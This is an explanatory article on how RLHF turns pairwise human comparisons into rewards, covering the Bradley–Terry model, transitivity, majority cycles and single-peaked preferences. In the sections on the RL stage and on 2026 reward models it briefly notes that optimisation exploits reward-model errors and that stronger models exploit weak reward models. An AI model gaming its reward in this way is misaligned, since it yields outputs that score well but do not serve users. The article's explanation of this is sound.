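# Intransitive preferences, the contrast effect, and when a reward function fails to rank responses

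## How do comparisons between responses become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. The model first learns to continue text from the internet, which gives it a lot of knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions. RLHF is one of the later stages that turn it into an assistant. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as tone, clarity or the right amount of detail. Most people would struggle to define a good explanation but can say which of two is better, so developers ask them for comparisons.

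Training requires a number for each answer. Numbers always fall into an order, so converting comparisons to numbers assumes that the preferences have an order too. But sometimes a majority of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no three numbers can match the majority's preferences. Researchers disagree about how common this is and how much it matters for language models.

### One prompt, three responses

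Suppose someone asks a model how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A is two correct sentences. Response B is a numbered list that covers fresh stains, dried stains and what not to do. Response C is friendlier, asks how old the stain is, and suggests cold water in the meantime. All three are usable, and different readers will like different ones.

Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the classic recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Developers first train the model on example questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Then they collect comparisons, in which a person called a labeller sees two responses, A and B, side by side and picks the better one. The same labeller, or another, compares B with C, or A with C. Labellers often answer on a graded scale. Anthropic's early work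 used eight points with no midpoint, so a labeller who found two responses equally good still had to favour one. Before training, developers usually discard the grades and keep only which response won. Meta tried using the strength of the preference for Llama 2, but stopped for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

InstructGPT's labellers instead ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into all of its pairs, which makes 36 pairs for nine responses. Pairs from one person's ranking can never form a cycle, even if that person would have produced one by judging each pair separately.

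Developers then use the winners and losers to train a reward model. A reward function gives each response to a prompt a single number, higher for better responses, and a reward model is a neural network trained to compute a reward function. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs the number.

In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and too much optimization against its scores will exploit its errors. In this classic version, no labeller looks at the new responses, so training relies entirely on the reward model's scores to judge them.

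### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual link between picks and numbers comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(A) for the reward of response A, and P(A ≻ B) for the preference probability, meaning the share of labellers, or of repeated judgements, that favour A over B. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

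σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When the reward gap r(A) − r(B) is zero, σ gives one half, so the model predicts that labellers will split evenly between the two responses. σ approaches 1 for large positive gaps and 0 for large negative ones. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of labellers will pick A. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

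The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, so a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

To fit the model, developers use the formula to infer rewards from the labellers' choices. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is small when the winner already has the higher reward and large when it has the lower one. The loss is 0.31 when the winner's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise the average loss, which is logistic regression on reward differences. If 73 of 100 labellers chose A over B and there were no other data,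 the fitted reward for A would be almost exactly 1 higher than the reward for B.

If a third response, C, has r(C) = 0, the gap between B and C is 1, so the model predicts 73% for B over C. The gap between A and C is 2, so it must predict 88% for A over C. Any two of the three predictions determine the third, because only two of the gaps are independent. Real labellers don't have to follow this pattern and might prefer A to C only 55% of the time, or even prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry reward model can then only fit a compromise between the observed preference rates.

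Both textbooks treat the formula as a useful approximation rather than a law of psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading it as a local approximation that gives a simple loss, and Lambert says it often works well in RLHF.

### Reward models in 2026

Lambert's November 2026 edition still lists the Bradley–Terry reward model as the most common kind. RLHF is now a smaller part of training than it was in 2022. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer automatically and reward the model for being right, without using preferences. Comparisons are still used mainly where there is no right answer to check, as in ordinary chat. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model that learns from several specialist teacher models. One of them, an alignment teacher trained by RLHF, handled 20% of the prompts in one stage of this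 learning and 30% in the next.

*CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift from reward models that output only a score to generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Many of these read two responses at once. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) scores each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and adds a ranking score to break ties. NVIDIA generated 16 responses to each prompt, and comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons. Instead, it arranged the responses in a ring and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16. A response's basic reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. NVIDIA used a larger generative judge for chat in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) because stronger language models had become better at exploiting weak reward models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses automatic checks for logic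 and code. For tasks without a checkable answer, it uses a generative judge that compares each response with one fixed reference response and is trained with a loss resembling the Bradley–Terry loss.

It isn't settled whether generative or Bradley–Terry reward models work better. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative models generalise better, while Lambert finds that generative models tend to trail on the benchmarks built for reward models. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. In tests from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that output only a score did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and generative ones improved a good deal between 7 and 32 billion.

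A judge that sees two responses together could favour A over B, B over C and C over A. But the reinforcement learning step in these systems needs one number per response, and converting the comparisons into numbers removes the cycle. With a fixed reference, each response's number measures how well it does against that reference, so the responses can be put in order even if the judge would rank A and C the other way in a direct comparison. In NVIDIA's ring, a response's number also depends on which neighbours it happened to get, so the scoring isn't strictly a reward function, although the 16 responses still end up in an order. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method from 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, using a loss with the Bradley–Terry assumption built in.

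### Transitivity, orders and cycles

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. "Taller than" is transitive in the same way, because if Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, then Ana is taller than Cal. "Beats" in rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, since rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Preferences that contain a loop like this, called a cycle, are intransitive.

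A total order is a ranking that places every pair of items, is transitive and has no ties, like the finishing order of a race without dead heats. "Is an ancestor of" is transitive but doesn't rank two sisters, so it doesn't put a family in a total order. If ties are allowed, the ranking is a total preorder. Exam marks give a total preorder, because two students can both score 71, but if Ana outscores Ben and Ben outscores Carl, Ana must outscore Carl. A reward function can also give two responses the same number, so it produces a total preorder rather than a total order.

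### Three meanings of "preference"

Writers on RLHF use "preference" for at least three things, and a failure of transitivity means something different for each.

Sometimes "preference" means one person's judgement on one occasion, such as a labeller clicking A over B. A single click can't be intransitive, and although three clicks on three pairs can form a cycle, that may not mean much. If a labeller firmly ranks A above B above C but hits the wrong button one time in ten, independently each time, her three clicks will form a cycle 9% of the time just because of those slips.

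"Preference" can also mean one person's stable ranking, the order she would give again on another day. If she keeps choosing response A over B, B over C, and C over A across many repetitions, slips no longer explain the cycle, and the natural conclusion is that she has no ranking of the three. This is a much stronger claim about how people decide, and the usual citation for it is a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky.

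The third meaning of "preference" is the share of a population that favours one response over another. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines a preference as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers one response to another. A is majority-preferred to B when P(A ≻ B) is above one half. The corresponding form of transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are both at least one half, then so is P(A ≻ C). A population can violate this even when each person ranks the responses consistently, because people want different things, and different majorities can favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

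Preference datasets don't distinguish disagreement between labellers from inconsistency within each labeller. If 73% of the picks went to A, 73 labellers in 100 might always prefer A, or every labeller might pick A 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula fits the same difference in score between A and B in both cases. Lambert lists it as an open question whether developers should treat disagreement between labellers as noise or as a signal.

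### How the objection reached RLHF

Two papers at the same 2024 machine learning conference made this objection to RLHF. Munos and colleagues argued that a reward model cannot represent non-transitive preferences because it assigns a single score to each option. They cited Tversky but noted that researchers have long debated whether individuals have such preferences, and added that a population can have them even if no individual does. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made the stronger claim that assuming a reward function exists is equivalent to assuming a total order over behaviour. They cited Tversky against that assumption for individuals, and a 1954 paper by Kenneth May against it for groups.

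Machine learning researchers had already been working without a reward model since at least 2009 on "dueling bandits", problems in which an algorithm learns only from comparisons between options. The two papers brought this idea to the method behind ChatGPT, and each proposed a replacement that trains a model to win comparisons directly. The evidence they cited for intransitivity was decades old and did not involve text from a language model. Swamy and colleagues tested their method on intransitive preferences in simulated control tasks, but they constructed those preferences themselves by combining sub-populations.

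Other researchers have since accepted the objection without giving up reward models. In economics, the standard justification for scoring options with one number is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which requires preferences to satisfy several conditions, including transitivity. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, but that almost everyone still trains on pairwise picks with the Bradley–Terry loss.

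## Why does a reward function imply a total order?

Swamy and colleagues call a reward function equivalent to a total order. They mean that any preferences a reward function describes form an order, and that any preferences that form an order can be described by some reward function. Economists proved both claims long ago for utility functions, their version of reward functions, and neither claim depends on the Bradley–Terry formula.

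### From rewards to an order

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) show in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that numerical rewards always give a total preorder. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so every pair of responses is ranked or tied. The ranking is also transitive, because if r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(B) ≥ r(C), then r(A) ≥ r(C). If no two responses have equal rewards, it is a total order. The order only covers responses to the same prompt, since labellers don't compare responses to different prompts.

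Suppose the preferences over the three wine-stain answers are A over B, B over C and C over A. A reward function would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). Together these imply r(A) > r(A), which is impossible. A larger network, more data or more responses wouldn't help. Swamy and colleagues give an example with four options in which only three form a cycle, and that is enough to rule out a reward function for all four. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a reward as projecting all the comparisons onto one ordered axis, which can't represent a cycle.

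### From an order to rewards

Osborne and Rubinstein also show the converse, that numbers can represent any ranking of a finite set of options, with ties allowed. They assign 1 to each of the least-liked options, 2 to each of the least-liked options that remain, and so on until none are left. The resulting numbers reproduce the ranking but carry no other information, since 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 1000 describe the same order.

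A similar method works for an infinite set if it is countable, meaning that its members can be put in a numbered list. We go down the list and give each new option a number between those of the options ranked just below and just above it. Such a number always exists because there is a real number between any two different real numbers. Tversky (1969) states in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that an ordinal scale requires transitivity, and that transitivity is enough for one if the alternatives are finite or countable.

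For larger sets, a utility function may not exist even when the preferences are transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein give an example they credit to the economist Gérard Debreu. The options are pairs of real numbers between 0 and 1. A person prefers the pair with the higher first number or, if the first numbers are equal, the pair with the higher second number. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words this way. Suppose a utility function u described them. For every first number x, she prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so there is a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). The gaps for different values of x can't overlap, because she prefers any pair with a higher first number. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so u can't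 exist.

This problem doesn't arise for text. A language model builds its responses from a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many responses of each length, and listing them from shortest to longest makes the whole set countable. A reward function could therefore describe the preferences of a labeller who cares about correctness first and uses friendliness only to break ties. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with a cinema that has 40 rows of 50 seats. Someone who wants to sit as far back as possible, and then as far left as possible, can score each seat as 50 × row − column + 1. Moving back one row adds 50 points, while moving across a row changes the score by at most 49.

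### Matching every majority

RLHF data usually come from many people, so we need a rule that relates the share of labellers who prefer A over B to the rewards of A and B. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses a very loose rule. A reward function "captures" the preferences if A has a higher reward than B whenever a majority prefers A to B. A majority of 51% imposes the same requirement as one of 99%. The paper also assumes that no pair is tied, which is always true when the number of labellers is odd.

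For any set of three or more responses, Liu and colleagues prove that a reward function captures the preferences if and only if there is no majority cycle. Their proof uses the fact that any cycle of more than three responses contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Since there are no ties, either B beats D or D beats B. If B beats D, then A, B and D form a cycle. If D beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. In a longer cycle, the same argument applies to the second and last responses. Either they form a cycle of three with the first response, or removing the first response leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this eventually produces a cycle of three.

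It follows that someone who has a majority verdict on every pair only needs to check triples. For nine responses, that means 84 triples.

The triple check needs the assumption about ties. In another proof, Liu and colleagues use four labellers with the rankings ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA. Three labellers prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle of four. But the labellers split evenly on A against C and on B against D, so no three responses form a cycle. The main result still holds with ties if one checks for cycles of every length.

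Half of the main proof is the argument that numbers cannot keep decreasing around a cycle. For the other half, we assume there is no cycle and build a line of responses in which each one beats the next. We put each new response directly in front of the first response in the line that it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Everything ahead of the new response beats it, so each response in the line still beats the next. Each response must also beat everything further down the line, because if a later response beat an earlier one, those two and the responses between them would form a cycle. A reward function that assigns decreasing numbers from the front of the line to the back therefore agrees with every majority.

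Liu and colleagues describe their impossibility result as particularly strong because their definition of "captures" is so weak. The result applies to every reward function, whatever formula connects rewards to preferences. It shows that when majority preferences form a cycle, any reward function must fail to match at least one of them. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, giving them rewards of 2, 1 and 0 matches the first two majorities and gets only C against A wrong. Liu and colleagues also conclude that RLHF-trained models will fail to represent human preferences effectively when there are cycles, but the theorem by itself doesn't show this. Nor does it address whether rewards should match every majority, and it matters less to someone who wants them to measure something else, such as how often a response wins on average.

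### What Bradley–Terry adds

Cycles are a problem for any model that ranks responses by a numerical reward, though researchers often describe them as a problem for the Bradley–Terry model in particular. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), for example, explains that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle because its rewards are transitive. Replacing the logistic function with another increasing curve wouldn't help, because the rewards would still be numbers. The Bradley–Terry model also constrains how large the majorities are.

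Suppose 70% of labellers prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The odds are 7 to 3 in each case. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds for a pair equal e raised to the power of the reward gap. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so its odds are the product of the other two odds:

(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, so P(A ≻ C) = 49/(49 + 9) = 49/58 ≈ 0.845.

If only 60% of labellers prefer A to C, the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit these responses. But the majorities are still transitive, and the rewards 2, 1 and 0 match all of them. So a Bradley–Terry model's poor predictions of preference rates are not by themselves evidence of a cycle.

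The 0.845 comes from Bradley–Terry's logistic curve. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) treats Bradley–Terry as one of a family of models where P(A ≻ B) = F(r(A) − r(B)). F can be any curve that never falls as the gap grows and that treats the two responses symmetrically. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's model from the 1920s, which also belongs to this family, uses the cumulative normal distribution and would put P(A ≻ C) at about 0.853.

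Several conditions fall between a bare order and the Bradley–Terry model in strength. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines three, which all apply when P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are both at least one half.

| Condition | Requirement for P(A ≻ C) | If P(A ≻ B) = 0.7 and P(B ≻ C) = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least one half | At least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the other two | At least 0.6 |
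| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the other two | At least 0.7 |
| Bradley–Terry | Fixed exactly by the other two | About 0.778 |

Preferences that satisfy the condition in one row also satisfy the conditions in the rows above it. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) sets out this hierarchy. Liu and colleagues' theorem concerns the top row, weak stochastic transitivity, because without ties this condition holds exactly when there is no majority cycle.

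Every model in the F(r(A) − r(B)) family satisfies the strong condition. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains this with distances on a line. If A is above B and B is above C, the distance from A to C is at least as large as the distance from A to B or from B to C. A larger distance never means a smaller majority, so the majority for A over C is at least as large as either of the other two.

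Real preferences could easily break the strong condition without forming a cycle. For example, labellers might compare the short wine-stain answer, A, with a copy that has one typo, A′. Perhaps 98% prefer A, because the typo is the only difference. The typo hardly matters when either version is compared with the friendly answer, C, so perhaps 53% prefer A to C and 52% prefer A′ to C. The majorities rank A above A′ above C, with no cycle. But the strong condition and Bradley–Terry both require at least 98% to prefer A to C.

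The economists He and Natenzon (2023) study a model that allows for this. It divides the reward gap by a measure of how different the two options are. In the notation used here, the formula given in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) is

P(A ≻ B) = F((r(A) − r(B)) / d(A, B)),

where d(A, B) is the distance between A and B. The distance between A and A′ is tiny, so even a small reward gap produces a lopsided vote. He and Natenzon prove that this model fits exactly when the preference probabilities are moderately transitive, apart from a detail about equal probabilities. The response with the higher reward still wins every majority, so the model still implies a total preorder even though it drops the strong condition.

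### Noisy rewards

One common justification for the Bradley–Terry model is that labellers perceive the true rewards with noise. Economists call this a random utility model. Each time a labeller compares two responses, she perceives each one's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the higher sum. Gumbel-distributed errors give the Bradley–Terry model, and normally distributed errors give Thurstone's (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018, *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*).

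Noisy rewards don't always produce transitive majorities, but Makhijani and Ugander prove that they do if the errors are independent and identically distributed. This means that knowing the error for one response doesn't help predict the error for another, and that all the errors come from the same distribution. The difference between two such errors has the same symmetric distribution for every pair, so P(A ≻ B) depends only on the reward gap, as in the F(r(A) − r(B)) family. These models therefore satisfy the strong condition as well as the weak one.

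If the errors are independent but come from different distributions, even the weak condition can fail. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate this with Efron's dice, a set of four unusual dice:

- A has four 4s and two 0s.
- B has a 3 on every side.
- C has two 6s and four 2s.
- D has three 5s and three 1s.

Die A beats die B two times in three, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A equally often. C has the highest average roll, 3.33, but usually loses to B, whose average is 3. C also beats A five times in nine, so A, B and C form a cycle even without D. If the dice were responses, B would be one that every reader finds decent, and C would be one that a third of readers love and the rest find mediocre.

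The errors can also be correlated. If each labeller has a fixed ranking, drawing a labeller at random sets her opinion of every response at once. This mixture of rankings is still a random utility model, but its majorities can form a cycle, as they do in Liu and colleagues' example of three equal groups with different rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model's own choices. A model's repeated choices among the same items can form a cycle that looks incoherent, even if each choice follows one of several consistent orderings.

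## How can three consistent labellers produce a cycle over three responses?

Three labellers with ordinary rankings are enough to produce a majority cycle. Suppose someone tells a model that they have had a headache for three days and asks what to do. The model could give any of three answers:

- Response A is brief. It recommends an ordinary painkiller, and a visit to the doctor if the headache lasts a week.
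- Response B is thorough. It covers the common causes, the treatment for each, and the warning signs that need urgent care.
- Response C is cautious. It gives no opinion on the cause and advises phoning a doctor today.

Labeller 1 wants a direct answer. She ranks A first, B second because its answer is longer, and C last because it doesn't answer. Labeller 2 worries about missing something serious. He ranks B first for its warning signs, C second because a doctor would check for them, and A last because it mentions none. Labeller 3 thinks people shouldn't diagnose themselves with a chatbot. She ranks C first, A second because it contains too little to do much harm, and B last because it gives a worried reader the most material for a wrong diagnosis.

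| Pair | Labeller 1 (A, B, C) | Labeller 2 (B, C, A) | Labeller 3 (C, A, B) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2 to 1 |

The cycle arises because a different pair of labellers makes up each majority: 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Nobody made a mistake or changed their mind. No labeller belongs to all three majorities, because anyone who did would have cyclic preferences. No response is a Condorcet winner, which is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Whichever answer the model gives, two of the three labellers would have preferred the same alternative.

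As the previous section showed, no reward function can match all three majorities, but each labeller's own ranking matches two. The order A, B, C contradicts only the majority for C over A. The order B, C, A contradicts only A over B, and the order C, A, B contradicts only B over C. The other three orders each contradict two majorities. The votes give no reason to choose one labeller's ranking over another's, since each response is ranked first once, second once and third once.

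### Condorcet's example and its modern uses

The Marquis de Condorcet published a cycle like this in 1785, in a book on probability and collective decisions. *The French Connection* (Barnett, 2020) translates his example, which has 60 voters and three candidates. A beats B by 33 votes to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Condorcet still thought elections should be decided by comparing candidates in pairs, and he proposed a way to resolve such cycles.

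Machine learning researchers usually use the version with three equal groups. Munos and colleagues give three people consistent scores for three responses, and show that two thirds of them prefer each response to the next around a cycle. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, have Ana, Bob and Carla rank red, green and blue. They argue that a model should name each colour a third of the time, because the group has no favourite. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) represents each rater's preferences as a grid of 1s and −1s, then averages the three grids. The averaged grid has a margin of one third at every step of the cycle, but it doesn't show that each rater was consistent.

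The authors made up all of these rankings, so the examples show that cycles are possible but not that they are common.

The three groups can differ in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) lets the shares of the three rankings vary. Only the B, C, A group prefers B to A, so a majority prefers A to B whenever that group is less than half of the total. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so the majorities form a cycle whenever each group is less than half. Even a very small group can complete a cycle if the other two are nearly equal in size. For example, if 49% rank the responses A, B, C, another 49% rank them B, C, A, and only 2% rank them C, A, B, then 51% prefer A to B, 98% prefer B to C, and 51% prefer C to A.

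### Any mix of rankings

A labeller could rank the three responses in any of six ways. The table below shows which steps of the cycle each ranking agrees with. The last two columns give the number of voters who hold each ranking in Condorcet's cycle and in another of his examples, which Barnett also translates.

| Ranking | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? | Voters in the cycle | Voters in the other example |
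| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No | 23 | 0 |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes | 17 | 19 |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| A, C, B | Yes | No | No | 0 | 23 |
| B, A, C | No | Yes | No | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | No | No | Yes | 8 | 16 |

To check a mix of rankings for a cycle, we count the voters who prefer A to B, those who prefer B to C, and those who prefer C to A. Liu and colleagues prove that the majorities form a cycle exactly when all three totals are above half or all three are below half. In the first case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and in the second the cycle runs the other way. In a simulation, about 6% of all possible mixes met this condition, though real labellers' rankings are unlikely to resemble a random mix.

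In Condorcet's cycle, 33 of the 60 voters prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C and 35 prefer C to A, so each of these preferences has a majority. In his other example, the corresponding totals are 25, 19 and 37. There is no cycle because C beats both A, by 37 to 23, and B, by 41 to 19. Yet the first choices are the same in both examples, with 23 voters for A, 19 for B and 18 for C. Asking labellers only for their favourite response therefore wouldn't reveal whether their majority preferences form a cycle.

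### How strong a cycle can be

Every ranking in the table agrees with either one or two of the three steps. No ranking agrees with all three, because that would make it a cycle. If we average over any mix of labellers with consistent rankings, it follows that

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2.

If all three majorities in a cycle are the same size, each can be at most two thirds, as in the headache example. Condorcet seems to have known this limit. In Barnett's translation, he writes that contradictions can't arise if a proposition needs "a plurality of one third" to pass. If he meant the winner's margin, this is the same limit, because a two-thirds majority wins by one third.

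One majority can be larger than two thirds if the others are smaller, as in the 51%, 98% and 51% example. But a unanimous preference can't be part of a three-way cycle. If everyone prefers B to C, the shares who prefer C to A and A to B add up to at most 100%, so they can't both be above 50%.

If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, more than half of the labellers must hold one of three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Each of these agrees with two of the three majority preferences, while every other ranking agrees with one. The probabilities that a random labeller holds each preference therefore sum to 1 plus the share of labellers with one of these three rankings. Each probability is above one half, so the sum is above 1.5 and the share is above one half. In Condorcet's cycle, 50 of the 60 voters hold one of these rankings.

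Longer cycles can have larger majorities. *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) shows that the largest majority every step can reach in a cycle of n options is (n − 1)/n, because each labeller's ranking must disagree with at least one of the n steps. The four labellers in the previous section, who formed a cycle of 3-to-1 majorities, reach the limit for four options. Usiskin also considers options whose scores vary independently, like rolls of separate dice. The limit is then about 0.618 for three options and two thirds for four, which is how often each of Efron's dice beats the next. The limit approaches three quarters as the number of options grows.

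### What a stronger cycle would prove

Suppose 70% of labellers prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Someone with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of these preferences, so no mix of consistent rankings can produce shares that sum to 2.1. If the same people judged all three pairs, at least 10% of them must have given cyclic answers. Slips that are equally likely on every pair can't explain a sum above 2 in a large sample, because they move each share towards one half and the sum towards 1.5. But if labellers find one pair much harder than the others, slips on that pair alone could push the sum above 2.

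Another explanation is that different people judged each pair, or that the same people judged them under different conditions. Each person could then still be consistent. In RLHF, developers often collect the three comparisons from different labellers. If they assign labellers to pairs at random, the groups should be similar and the limit should hold apart from sampling error. If they send one pair to doctors and another to the general public, the limit may not hold.

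A sum of 2 or less doesn't prove that individual labellers are consistent. If half of the labellers had the cycle A over B over C over A and the other half had the reverse cycle, every pair would split evenly and the sum would be 1.5, even though no labeller had a consistent ranking.

Psychologists use the same limit to study one person's repeated choices. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, write it as

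P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1.

This is equivalent because P(C ≻ A) = 1 − P(A ≻ C). It is known as the triangle inequality, and the reason for the name is clearer if we rearrange it:

P(C ≻ A) ≤ P(C ≻ B) + P(B ≻ A).

Anyone who ranks C above A must also rank C above B, or B above A, or both. The share of labellers who prefer C to A therefore cannot exceed the share who prefer C to B plus the share who prefer B to A. This is called the triangle inequality, because one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two combined. With up to five options, if the inequality holds for every three of them, some mix of rankings can reproduce all the preference probabilities. With six or more, it can hold for every three even though no such mix exists.

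Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the inequality with two academic advisers who each choose where to meet a student. One teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer meeting place. Over the three days, she picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. Her ranking changes from day to day, so her choices look irrational when combined, even though each day's ranking is consistent.

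The other adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. No mix of rankings can produce these rates, even though his majority choices are transitive and he seems more rational. He picks the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30% of the time, so the rates around the cycle add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and the most a mix of rankings can reach is 2. To fit that limit, he would have to pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

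The adviser who teaches in three buildings violates weak stochastic transitivity but satisfies the triangle inequality, while her colleague does the opposite. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) use both conditions to test language models' choices in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, and point out that neither implies the other. The choice of test depends on the question. If weak stochastic transitivity holds, a reward function can match every majority. A violation of the triangle inequality is evidence that the choices don't come from consistent rankings.

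### When cycles cannot arise

Labellers can disagree strongly without producing a cycle. Suppose three responses differ only in length, with A the shortest and C the longest. Each labeller has a favourite length and likes responses less the further they are from it in either direction. Someone who likes A best must rank them A, B, C, and someone who likes C best must rank them C, B, A. Someone who likes B best could put either A or C second. Such preferences, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948, are called single-peaked because a graph of how much a labeller likes each length rises to one peak and then falls.

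The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) proves that if an odd number of people have single-peaked rankings along the same line, their majority preferences are transitive. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and that B is between A and C on the line. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one person, so someone prefers C to A and A to B, and therefore ranks B last. But a single-peaked ranking can't put the middle response last. The same argument works if A or C is in the middle.

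For example, we can change one ranking in the original cycle:

- Labeller 1 ranks A, B, C.
- Labeller 2 ranks B, C, A.
- Labeller 3 ranks C, B, A, instead of C, A, B.

B now beats both A and C by 2 to 1, and C beats A by 2 to 1, so the majority ranking is B, C, A. B wins because it is the favourite of the median labeller, the one in the middle when labellers are ordered by favourite length. She and everyone who likes longer responses will vote for B over any shorter response, and she and everyone who likes shorter responses will vote for B over any longer one.

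The proof also gives a quick test for single-peaked rankings, because single-peaked labellers never rank the middle one of any three responses last. In the headache example, each response is somebody's last choice, so no way of lining them up makes all three rankings single-peaked. In Condorcet's example without a cycle, none of the 60 voters ranks C last, so all their rankings are single-peaked with C in the middle. In his example with a cycle, 25 voters rank A last, 10 rank B last and 25 rank C last.

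When rankings are single-peaked, ties among an even number of labellers can make the full majority relation intransitive, but strict majorities can't form a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies Black's result to AI benchmarks, treating each performance measure as a voter that ranks the models. If the number of measures is odd and their rankings are single-peaked, majority voting puts the models in a consistent order.

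Single-peakedness is hard to satisfy when there are many responses. Along a given line, four of the six possible rankings of three responses are single-peaked, but only 256 of the 362,880 rankings of nine are. Majority preferences can still avoid a cycle without it. For example, if 60% of labellers share one ranking, the majorities follow that ranking however the other 40% rank the responses.

Cycles are also impossible if the labellers can be ordered, for example by how much they know about medicine, so that for every pair of responses, opinion switches from one response to the other at most once along the order. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* calls these preferences single-crossing and shows that if the number of labellers is odd, the middle labeller's ranking is the majority ranking. In the headache example, no order of the three labellers works, because each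 of them is outvoted by the other two on one pair. Whoever is in the middle disagrees with both neighbours about that pair, so opinion switches twice.

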